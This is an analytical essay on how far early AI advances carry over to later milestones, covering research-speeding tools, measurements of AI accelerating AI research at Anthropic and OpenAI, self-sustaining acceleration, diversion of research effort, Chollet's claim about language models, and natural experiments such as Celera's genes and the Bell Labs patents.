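In 2023, readers of LessWrong argued about whether people worried about the dangers of AI had sped up its development by helping to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One thought they had sped it up by about five years. Another put the chance of a speedup of more than a decade at about 3 percent.

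A third participant accepted, for the sake of argument, that the companies had given research aimed at AGI a ten-year head start, but expected that a world without them would have reached AGI less than four years later. This implies a carry-over below 0.4. Demand from video games and other industries would have kept making chips faster and cheaper, so somebody would eventually have shown investors what large models could do, and the field could then have caught up quickly on much better hardware. Many leading researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever, would have worked on AI anyway.

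This argument depends on chips being the main obstacle. If the early companies also found ideas that could only be reached one after another, a latecomer with better chips would still have had to go through the same steps. The participant conceded this, but thought that progress so far had come mostly from trying many things and from hardware that made new designs possible. The early companies' demand for AI chips probably also made those chips better sooner, so without it, some of the hardware that latecomers were supposed to rely on might have arrived later.

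## Advances that make research itself faster

Some advances, such as programs that write code or run experiments, speed up everything a field does once it has them. The time a field gains by getting one early depends mostly on when it would otherwise have had it, although the gain may look as if it would keep growing.

### The work saved while waiting

Suppose a tool multiplies research speed by u and arrives δ months early. On the baseline path, researchers spend those δ months working without it. With the tool, they do the same work in δ/u months. From then on, both paths have the same work left and the same tool, so every later milestone comes earlier by

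time gained = δ − δ/u = δ · (1 − 1/u)

If a tool doubles research speed and arrives six months early, researchers do six months of work in three, and every later milestone comes three months early. The carry-over is the number of months later milestones move up for each month the tool does. For a tool that multiplies research speed by u, it is 1 − 1/u, which is below 1 however powerful the tool is.

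If nobody else would ever have built the tool, researchers would have worked without it until they reached the milestone. A milestone that would have been W months away without the tool then takes W/u months, where u is the factor by which the tool speeds up research. The gain, W · (1 − 1/u), is larger for more distant milestones.

| Research speed with the tool | Gain if the tool was coming six months later | Gain if it would never have come, milestone 1 year away | Gain if it would never have come, milestone 5 years away |
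|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1 month | 2 months | 10 months |
| 2 times | 3 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| 10 times | 5.4 months | 10.8 months | 54 months |

If rivals would have needed ten years to build a research tool, having it now brings forward any milestone due in those ten years by as much as it would if they would never have built it.

The formula also clears up the opening example, where an idea that came six months early made research a third faster. If the idea was coming anyway and researchers could do the same work more slowly in the meantime, both later milestones come only a month and a half early, not 9 and 15 months. If the idea was on the critical path, so that they could do nothing without it, u is effectively infinite and both milestones come the full six months early.

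### Speed-ups that were bound to happen

Ord makes a similar argument about history as a whole. He thinks any possible speed-up is probably inevitable, so someone who brings it about now only changes its date. His example is farming, which began independently in at least five parts of the world. His counterexample is the phonetic alphabet, which was invented only once and whose main effect may have been to speed up progress. He notes that scholars disagree about whether the industrial revolution would have happened if it had not started the way it did.

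He is right that the gain stops growing once the speed-up would have happened anyway. But he doesn't say how large the resulting advancement is, and it can be much smaller than the head start. A 1 percent speed-up that comes a thousand years early brings later history forward by only about ten years, while a large speed-up brings it forward by almost the whole head start. By Kremer's figures, population grew at least 50 times as fast between 10,000 BC and the year 1 as it had before. If farming caused all of that increase, starting it a century early would have brought later history forward by 98 years. That assumption gives farming too much credit, since in Kremer's model a growing population speeds up progress anyway.

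His examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Farming's five separate beginnings show that somebody would have started it, but not how soon. They were thousands of years apart, so the first region could have had a very long head start. The alphabet's single origin doesn't show that nobody else would have invented one, because people who had seen an alphabet could copy it. Scripts with one sign for each syllable did part of the same job, so u should compare the alphabet with those scripts, not with having no writing. AI tools are probably more like farming, since several companies are building very similar ones at the same time.

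An early speed-up can bring a lasting gain if it helps researchers find the next one. Ord points out that a steady succession of small speed-ups would produce exponential growth, and that growth would be even faster if each one hastened the next. If a tool that doubles research speed comes six months early, and the research it speeds up produces another such tool, the second tool and everything after it come three months early. If the second tool instead comes from outside on a fixed date, the lead after it shrinks to a month and a half, because the field then does the same work in half the time.

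### What holds the speed down

u measures the speed of research as a whole, and most tools help with only part of it. Suppose half of a ten-day project is writing code and the other half is deciding what to try, waiting for experiments and checking results. A tool that makes coding ten times faster cuts the project to 5.5 days, so u is 1.8 and a six-month head start brings later milestones forward by 2.7 months. If coding took no time at all, the project would still take five days, and the gain would be three months. In general, if a tool does a share f of the work s times as fast,

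time gained = δ · f · (1 − 1/s)

An early tool that automates half the work can therefore never gain more than half its head start.

Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and it already applies at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint as the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more of the code. Anthropic has reported that its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If writing code had been a quarter of their work and now took an eighth as long, u would be only about 1.3.

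Computing power also limits u. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 percent of its research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If a tool designs ten times as many experiments, running them all still takes more machines. Suppose thinking and computing contribute equally and can partly replace each other, so that progress is proportional to the square root of their product. Then ten times as much thinking with the same compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast. If every experiment instead needs a fixed amount of each and machines are already the limit, the extra thinking doesn't speed up research at all.

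In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for compute. They fitted two versions of their model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Diminishing returns can also make a speed-up temporary. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, starting with the ones within easy reach. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested this idea on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that each further 1 percent speed-up took people roughly 16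 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR had six AI models continue from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 to spend. AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

If a tool can make only easy improvements, the gain from getting it early depends on what researchers would have done while waiting for it. Suppose such a tool arrives six months early and can do four months' worth of easy improvements almost instantly, but nothing else. If researchers would have spent four of those six months making the improvements by hand, later milestones come about four months early. If they would have worked on hard problems and left the easy ones for the tool, the gain is close to zero.

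### How much AI speeds up AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, where collaborating means doing large parts of a task under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

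Anthropic made these ratings itself, using Claude. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level. Even if the grades are right, the share of work doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the 26 percent had taken up 26 percent of everyone's working time and now took none, u would be about 1.35. Tasks on which Claude collaborates would add to that, and time spent on supervision would offset some of the gain.

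OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart from a later OpenAI report, which Willison (2026) reproduces, shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. That is about half a day's pay for someone on $300,000 a year. Willison guesses that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending on this scale suggests that OpenAI finds the agents valuable, but it doesn't show how much sooner the research gets done.

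People's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers put the gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and an Anthropic survey in which researchers put it at about 4 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the Anthropic figure is very likely too high. An influential 2025 experiment even found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

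The most direct estimate comes from a METR study published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave METR access to data about how it trains its models, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

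METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, because the staff had put little effort into their answers and one person's speedup is not the same as the company's. The gap between a 12-fold and a 2-fold speedup is about what one would expect if AI greatly speeds up a few steps and doesn't affect the others.

If 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI, then progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. If all these tools had arrived six months earlier, later milestones would have come about two and a half months earlier. With METR's wider range, the gain is between just over one month and just under four.

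The 1.7 is a rough estimate. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that they might exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up easily checked work, such as coding and parts of mathematics, before other work, so u may be near 2 for some milestones and near 1 for others.

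Outsiders cannot check much of the study because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the deletions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

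CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. METR also found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

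### Whether the loop can sustain itself

If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress might keep accelerating by itself. People often call this recursive self-improvement, but Cunningham and Whitfill point out in a METR note (2026) that some people use the term for any feedback, while others use it only for fully autonomous research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs, such as the number of researchers and the amount of compute, stay fixed.

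The loop sustains itself if three numbers multiply to more than 1. The first is the return to research, called r in the earlier models. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much greater efficiency improves a model's capabilities. A 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The third is how much those added points raise research effort, which must grow at least 2.7-fold from the 6.5 points, or about 15 percent per point.

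They estimate that each point has raised researchers' productivity by about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a Claude model from February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. If AI now makes researchers 4 times as productive, the gain is 9 percent per point, and the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. If AI makes them only twice as productive, the loop has less than a third of that strength. The threshold may also be higher than 15 percent, because OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that research effort now grows more than threefold a year, which would put the return to research below 1.

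However, Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each extra point is growing, and METR calls the calibration very loose in its note and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The doubled pace at Anthropic does not settle the matter, because *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that rapid growth alone is not evidence that a loop has crossed the threshold, and that a loop just past it can look like ordinary acceleration at first.

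Crossing the threshold would make a head start last longer. A lead shrinks as outside effort grows, but a strong enough loop would leave little time for that growth. If outside effort grows threefold a year and the loop takes the field from the threshold to its limit in three months, a four-week lead would shrink only to about three weeks. A tool that started such a loop would also have a very high u, so nearly all of its head start would carry over.

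*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also notes that a loop of this kind widens the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. But the rival is still the same few months behind. An early advance would bring later advances forward by more than its own head start only if it set off a loop that would otherwise never have started, for example because governments would have stopped it first.

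Growth also depends on how long each round of the loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that capability can become infinite by a finite date, as in hyperbolic growth, only if the time per round shrinks towards zero. If every round takes at least some minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential.

Working in rounds also makes gains uneven. Suppose a company starts a training run every six months on fixed dates, and an idea comes two months early. One time in three, the idea is ready for an earlier run and gets used six months sooner. Otherwise it gains nothing, so the average gain is still two months. If each run instead starts as soon as the last one ends, an advance that shortens one run by two months lets every later run start two months earlier.

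A loop can also run out of compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they need more training compute than anyone has. After that, capability rises only as fast as new chips arrive. If the early advance doesn't change when those chips arrive, it doesn't bring later milestones any sooner, however fast the loop ran before it stalled.

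## Effort diverted from other ideas

An early success changes what people choose to work on. If a milestone needs several lines of research and one succeeds early, people may leave the others to work on it, and the milestone can arrive later than on the baseline path.

### Two lines of work

Suppose a milestone needs two lines of work that take 60 units of effort each. The field supplies 10 units a month and splits them evenly, so both lines finish in month 12. Now suppose someone finds an idea at the start that the first line would otherwise have reached in month 6, which saves that line 30 units. The first line now looks promising, and researchers move to it until the split is 8 to 2.

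The first line finishes after 30/8 = 3.75 months. By then the second has had 7.5 units of work and needs 52.5 more. If everyone moves to the second line, it takes another 5.25 months and finishes after 9 months in total. If the split stays at 8 to 2 because the first group goes on to follow-up problems, the second line finishes after 30 months.

| After the early idea | First line finishes | Second line finishes | Milestone that needs both |
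|---|---|---|---|
| Split stays even and nobody changes lines | month 6 | month 12 | no change |
| 8 to 2, then everyone moves over | month 3.75 | month 9 | 3 months earlier |
| The same, but newcomers need two months to learn the second line | month 3.75 | month 10.6 | 1.4 months earlier |
| 8 to 2 for good | month 3.75 | month 30 | 18 months later |

In the second row, crowding into the first line does no harm because effort moves freely, as it could in the pool of ten ideas. The second line is delayed when too few people move back to it. It can still finish on time if the 8 to 2 split lasts seven and a half months and everyone then joins the second line. If people only return to an even split, each month at 8 to 2 delays the second line by about 18 days.

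The idea's head start is six months, so its carry-over is 0.5 if everyone moves over and −3 if the split stays the same. A milestone that needs only the first line comes 8.25 months early, a carry-over of about 1.4, because the idea saves six months by itself and crowding saves another 2.25. Whether crowding helps therefore depends on whether the milestone needs the neglected line.

New money and people can make up for some of the loss. If the second line of research gets only a fifth of the field's effort, the total has to rise from 10 units a month to 25 for that line to get its original 5.

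### Why people crowd in

The economics paper *On the Direction of Innovation* examines whether competition sends researchers to the right problems. It assumes a fixed number of researchers and a reward that goes to whoever solves a problem first. Nobody owns an unsolved problem, so anyone can join the search. In the paper's simplest example, two researchers have two periods to work on a problem worth 3 and another worth 1. In each period, one researcher working alone on a problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it. Two working on the same problem have only a 1/2 chance between them, because they partly repeat each other's work.

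With these numbers, a researcher whose colleague has chosen the valuable problem expects to earn 1.25 by joining in and 0.90 by starting on the other one. Both therefore start on the valuable problem and together expect 2.50, compared with 2.55 if they had split up. That difference is small, but splitting up matters more for a milestone that needs both solutions. The chance of having both after two periods is 25 percent if the researchers start on the same problem and 37.5 percent if they split up.

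A newcomer to a crowded problem takes rewards that others would have won, and has little reason to care that the problem, if left alone, would still be available to everyone next period. In the full model, with many researchers and a cost of changing lines of research, both effects push too many people into the most rewarding lines. A rough calculation based on estimates of patent values suggests that research under competition could be worth only 28 percent of what it would be worth under the best allocation.

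The 72 percent loss comes entirely from researchers switching between lines of work, not from slower progress. In this version of the model, new problems keep arriving and the field solves them at the same rate under either allocation. There is no loss if researchers lose nothing by switching and doubling their number doubles the rate of discovery. Everyone then works on the best problem, then the next best, and so on, as in the row of the table where everyone moves over.

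Firms may choose the wrong research projects. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, found that firms race to easy projects of less value, and also work on difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value. Patents and prizes may not correct this, because the right reward for an invention depends on what people could have discovered instead. An early AI idea that makes one line of research easier could start a race to that line at the expense of more valuable work.

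When a field becomes more lucrative, new firms enter, and this can shift effort toward easier but less valuable inventions. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) gives an example in which a vaccine is worth 10 and an easier drug treatment 6, but whichever comes second loses half its value. Developing the vaccine first is worth more in total (10 + 3 = 13) than developing the drug first (6 + 5 = 11). But with many competitors, each firm has only a small chance of making the second invention, so it cares mostly about making the first, which favors the drug because it is quicker to develop.

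One study estimated the effect of racing with data on hundreds of firms in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic, before governments began large subsidies. A planner maximising total benefit would have had 74 percent more firms working on vaccines. Most of that gap arose because firms could not earn the full social value of a vaccine, and only a small part came from racing. The evidence for a strong racing effect is therefore limited, even in a field that hundreds of firms entered at once. But it suggests that when an early advance attracts money, neglected lines of research may get a smaller share of that money than they had of earlier funding.

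### Methods that improve with use

People who join a line of research also make it better for those who come later by writing software for it, teaching it to students and learning which settings work. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) assumed that each technology improves as more people adopt it. He showed that chance events can then lock an economy into a technology that isn't the best one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily undo the lock-in. The lock-in can be stronger if people also choose according to what they expect others to choose.

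Suppose method A is worth 5 to its first user, and its value rises by 1 with each person who uses it. Method B is worth 6 to its first user, and its value rises by 2 with each person who uses it. The first researcher picks B, and so does everyone after, so no one uses A.

Now suppose an early idea raises A's starting value to 10. The first researcher picks A, and again everyone follows. The twentieth user gets 29 from A, but would have got 44 from B if the others had chosen it. If the idea had come after ten people had taken up B, the next person would have got 26 from B and only 10 from A, so nobody would have switched. The head start decides which method the field uses, and the effect can last long after the idea would have arrived anyway. But this happens only if the head start changes the order. If A's improvement was going to come first anyway, getting it a year sooner doesn't change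 the choice.

Lock-in is probably weaker in research than in Arthur's examples of competing technologies. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, describes how railways benefit from sharing a track gauge with the lines they connect to. A laboratory can use a method that nobody else uses, although it has to build more of its own tools.

Computer chips are more like a railway track gauge, since few researchers can afford to design their own. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Good ideas then look like failures until suitable machines exist. She expected the problem to grow as manufacturers built more specialised chips, because pursuing ideas outside the mainstream would cost more.

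Suppose chip makers in the two-line example respond to the early idea by building for the first line, so work on the second line takes twice the effort. Even if everyone moves to the second line in month 3.75, it finishes in month 15, three months later than on the baseline path.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to generative AI. Chips tuned for transformers could lead the field to neglect text diffusion, which generates a whole passage by gradually correcting noise. But the paper also notes that concentrating on what current hardware does well can speed up progress, as it did when neural networks began to run on graphics chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which creates demand for them.

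Hooker's argument is hard to test because there is no record of what an idea could have done if it never got suitable hardware. Her historical examples are ideas that eventually succeeded, so they show that a lack of suitable hardware can delay an idea, but not how often this happens.

### Whether researchers have narrowed their work

*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) measured the range of topics in AI preprints. The range widened at first as deep learning spread to new uses, then stopped widening and may have begun to shrink. Companies worked mainly on language, computer vision and information retrieval, a narrower range than that of universities and public bodies. Elite American universities that often worked with companies also covered a comparatively narrow range, while smaller institutions may have helped to keep the overall range wide.

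This fits the crowding models, but it doesn't show that crowding delayed anything. A field may narrow because researchers have learned which topics are worth pursuing. The measurements also stop before ChatGPT's release, and the money that followed could have either concentrated research further or paid for more work on every topic.

A better test would follow individual researchers after a new method or tool arrived without warning, so that they could not have changed their plans in advance. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, ran such a test with the Kinect, a motion-sensing device that Microsoft sold for its game console. Hackers soon adapted it for other uses, and it automated motion-sensing tasks that had previously taken researchers much more effort.

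Furman and Teodoridis compared the topics of researchers' papers before and after the Kinect's launch. Researchers produced more afterward, and their ideas became more varied and moved further from their earlier work. The change was larger among researchers new to motion sensing. So a new tool can quickly pull in outsiders, as the 8 to 2 split assumes, but it can also broaden research. The Kinect was a cheap aid to many kinds of project, and a large language model that needs billions of dollars of compute may have a different effect. The change in topics also doesn't show whether the work researchers left behind slowed down.

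### Did language models set back general AI?

In June 2024 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the strongest claim of this kind. He told Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He argued that OpenAI had led other laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that the excitement it created about large language models had drawn in all the resources that could have gone to other approaches.

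François Chollet said in 2024 that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, both by leading labs to stop publishing frontier research and by drawing effort into language models. Only the second cause is diversion, so the delay he attributed to it must be shorter than the total. He thought language models were "an off-ramp on the path to AGI", a line of research that AGI didn't need. In his view, progress was faster in 2015 and 2016, with a thousand times fewer people, because they explored more directions.

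Chollet's evidence about language models came from ARC, a set of visual puzzles he had designed so that memorised answers wouldn't help. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to supply the missing half of a new pair. According to Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*, the best AI systems solved 34 percent of the tasks in June 2024, while most people could solve 84 percent. Chollet also thought researchers had neglected ARC because it was hard. Researchers prefer benchmarks on which someone has already made a breakthrough, since they can then try to beat the first team, so they crowd onto the same benchmarks as well as the same ideas.

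Patel replied that larger models seemed to learn more general patterns, and that supporters of scaling expected to add reinforcement learning or extra thinking time fairly easily. Chollet said this addition was the important part. The best ARC entry at the time, a small language model by Jack Cole, was trained on millions of generated puzzles and then retrained on each test puzzle. Without the retraining, it would have scored 1 or 2 percent.

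Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80 percent within a year. Six months later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5 percent with far more computing power than contest entries were allowed. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 percent on the original ARC, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. The foundation, which grew out of Chollet's contest, had by then released a harder, interactive version. The best score on it at its launch in March 2026 was about half a percent. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent in the foundation's standard test setup, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

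Chollet seems to have been right that the language models of 2024 lacked something important, but wrong that researchers would have to abandon language models to add it. Reasoning models are still language models, so in the example's terms, researchers found much of what the second line was supposed to supply by continuing along the first. This makes the "off-ramp" claim hard to defend, at least for the abilities that ARC tests. But the foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and high scores don't show how soon another approach would have reached them with the same funding.

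The growth of the field also weakens the claim that language models diverted effort from other ideas. If a thousand times as many people work on AI now as in 2015, and 99 percent of them work on language models, the remaining 1 percent is still ten times the size of the whole field in 2015. Many of the newcomers presumably came because of language models and would not otherwise have worked on other approaches. Those approaches could still have lost their best people or their access to compute, which a count of people doesn't measure.

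Chollet later shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five. If AGI arrives in 2030, a setback of five to ten years would mean that the field would otherwise have reached it between 2020 and 2025, with much less money and compute than it has had.

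## Evidence on whether later work moved

Nobody can test Chollet's claim directly, because nobody has seen an AI field that developed without large language models. In other fields, though, a contract, a war or a lawsuit has sometimes made results available earlier or later for reasons unrelated to how promising they were. Economists call such events natural experiments, and in a few cases have measured what happened to later work.

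### Genes that one company controlled

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began sequencing human DNA, or reading its letters in order, in 1990. A private company, Celera, started its own effort in 1999 and published an incomplete draft in 2001. The public project put its results online for anyone to use, and by 2003 it had covered every gene in Celera's draft. Until then, Celera charged for access to the genes that only it had sequenced, and firms had to negotiate a licence to make products from them. Drug companies paid millions of dollars a year for the data, although they knew it would soon be free.

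Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, followed the 1,682 genes that Celera controlled, about 6 percent of the total, to see whether scientists later did less work on them. From 2001 to 2009, the Celera genes averaged 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3 percent of the Celera genes led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others.

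Part of that gap reflects which genes were left to Celera. The public project had sequenced genes of known medical importance first, so the remaining genes had attracted fewer papers even before anyone sequenced them. After adjusting for this, Williams puts the gap at 20 to 30 percent, though her figures for publications alone imply only 12 to 15 percent.

Her cleanest comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public project reached 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers about a gene does not predict the year the project reached it. So the second group waited an extra year more or less by accident. Once both groups were free, scientists published about equally often on each. But they had linked fewer genes in the late group to a trait or disease, and that gap lasted through 2009, when the data end.

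Williams then compared the early group in each year with the late group one year later and found no statistically significant difference in any year. This fits an equal shift, with a carry-over of about 1. For the late group to catch up, scientists would have had to work harder on it than on the early group for a while, and they did not.

The test can't rule out a somewhat smaller carry-over. The direct gap between the groups was statistically significant in only four years, which did not include 2009. If the late group had recovered a few months of its lost year, the comparison might well not have shown it.

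Celera may also have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome. The public project planned to finish in 2005, but moved the date to 2003 after Celera announced its plans. If competition caused that change, and later work on most genes happened sooner as a result, the gain would far outweigh a year or two lost on 6 percent of them. Williams's estimates don't include this possible gain, because they compare genes with one another after Celera had entered.

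### Scientists cut off by war

Before the First World War, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Allied scientists also kept Germans out of many international conferences until 1926.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the delays using the library's entry stamps and tracked 8,734 scientists who held university posts in 1914. They compared scientists whose subjects had relied on leading research from enemy countries with those whose subjects had relied on leading research from home. Their main example is American biochemists and biologists. Before the war, 32 percent of the biochemists' citations to leading research were to research from the enemy side, mostly Germany, compared with 6 percent of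 the biologists'.

After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. The fall was about twice as large for dependence on the most cited 1 percent of research as for dependence on the top 3 percent, so losing access to the very best work caused most of the decline. The result held after Iaria and colleagues adjusted for deaths and fighting on home soil, which were other ways the war could have hurt these scientists, and after they left out the chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas.

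The affected scientists still had not recovered in 1930, when the data end, although German journals had been arriving nearly on time since 1927. Losing a third of each year's output from 1915 to 1930 adds up to more than five years of work. If the delay was 16 months, the longest the journals were late, the carry-over is about 4. But the scientists also lost conferences and personal contact, so the delay could be counted as the whole 12 years until the boycott ended, which gives a carry-over of about 0.4.

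Even the lower figure may overstate how far the subject itself fell behind. The sample includes only people who already had posts in 1914, so it leaves out younger scientists, who may have picked up the new work quickly once the journals returned. Paper counts are also only a rough guide to when a field reaches its milestones, since a biochemist who published a third less might have reached an important result at almost the same time.

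### The Bell Labs patents

Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented, was the research arm of the Bell System, the company that ran most of the American telephone network. In 1956 the company settled a government antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license all its existing patents for free and to stay out of every industry except telecommunications. The settlement covered 7,820 patents, regardless of how promising they seemed.

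Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared later patents that cited Bell's with later patents that cited closely matched inventions from other companies. According to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), citations to the two groups followed the same path until 1956. Bell's patents then drew more citations until 1960 or 1961, roughly when they expired.

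In a 2017 version of the paper, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that citations rose 17 percent over the first five years, or by about 1,000. New companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two thirds of the increase. A 17 percent increase over five years equals about ten months of ordinary follow-on work. The free licences came roughly five years before the patents would have expired, and dividing the ten months by those five years gives a carry-over of about 0.17. This assumes inventors would not have done the extra work after 1961 anyway.

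All of the increase came from outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, access to the patents was not the limiting factor, because Bell's operating companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own factory, so a rival who could use the patents had nobody to sell to.

The effect looks larger for whole areas of technology. Watzinger and colleagues found 25 percent more patents in areas containing freed Bell patents than in similar areas without any, and the number kept rising after the first five years. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, credited the antitrust case with allowing the commercial semiconductor industry "to really get started". If that is right, the release raised the pace of later work and didn't only make it happen sooner. But semiconductors were about to grow quickly anyway, and a comparison between areas of technology can't fully separate the effect of the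 licences from that growth.

Access doesn't always matter this much. Watzinger and colleagues cite a study by Bhaven Sampat and Williams that found patents on genes had no effect on later research. Celera restricted access through contracts, which may have deterred scientists in ways that patents did not.

### One topic and the whole field

A large effect on one topic can occur without any effect on the field as a whole. Suppose scientists write 100 papers a year on each of two topics, and a restriction on the first shifts ten of those papers to the second. The topics now get 90 and 110 papers a year, a gap of 20, but the total is still 200.

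Williams raises the possibility that scientists wrote about other genes instead of Celera's. She estimates that scientists would have written about 1,400 more papers on Celera's genes if they had worked on them as often as on the others. Spread across the other 26,200 genes, those papers would add only about 0.05 per gene to an average of about 2.2, a difference too small to detect. She also cites surveys suggesting that biomedical researchers change projects when they can't get the data or materials they want.

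Watzinger and colleagues checked whether inventors had cited Bell's patents in place of others and found that this did not explain the increase. But people who built on Bell's patents might otherwise have invented something unrelated.

All three studies compare two groups over the same years, so they also miss anything that speeds up both groups equally. If free transistor patents helped inventors everywhere, including those who built on the matched patents, the 17 percent figure is too low. Using more similar topics as controls makes this problem worse, because those topics are also more likely to benefit. If an early AI idea made every later milestone arrive six months earlier, the effect would not show up in a comparison of two groups of AI researchers.

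### A jump or a change of pace

To see whether a whole field moved, we have to compare it with its own past. On a graph of capability over time, the line jumps if all later advances come earlier by the same amount, and gets steeper if progress speeds up.

Suppose a capability index normally rises 8 points a year, and an idea worth 4 points, or six months of progress, arrives today. The table shows how many points the index gains from today under different models.

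| Model | After 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early idea | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Lucky draw from a fixed pool | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Step on a ladder | 6 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Pace rises to 15 points a year | 3.8 | 7.5 | 15 | 30 |

After a lucky draw, the index stays flat until the rest of the field passes it, then returns to its old trend line. After a step on a ladder, it stays 4 points above that line, but if research effort doubles every year for outside reasons, the gap roughly halves every year. In the earlier models, only tools that speed up research itself and faster growth in spending or other effort keep the line steeper.

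After six months, the last two rows are almost the same. It takes a year or two of data to tell them apart, and by then other advances have usually arrived. Several steps in quick succession would also look like a rise in pace, and would be one for as long as they continued.

### What Epoch AI's index shows

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 percent faster than the earlier pace of about 8 points a year. A later Epoch AI estimate, with data to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about 16 points a year.

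The faster pace has lasted too long for one ordinary jump to explain it. Between April 2024 and September 2026, the index would have risen about 19 points at the old pace of 8 points a year, and about 36 at the new one. A single jump would have to account for the 17-point difference, or about two years of progress at the old pace, and the index should then have returned to that pace, but it has not.

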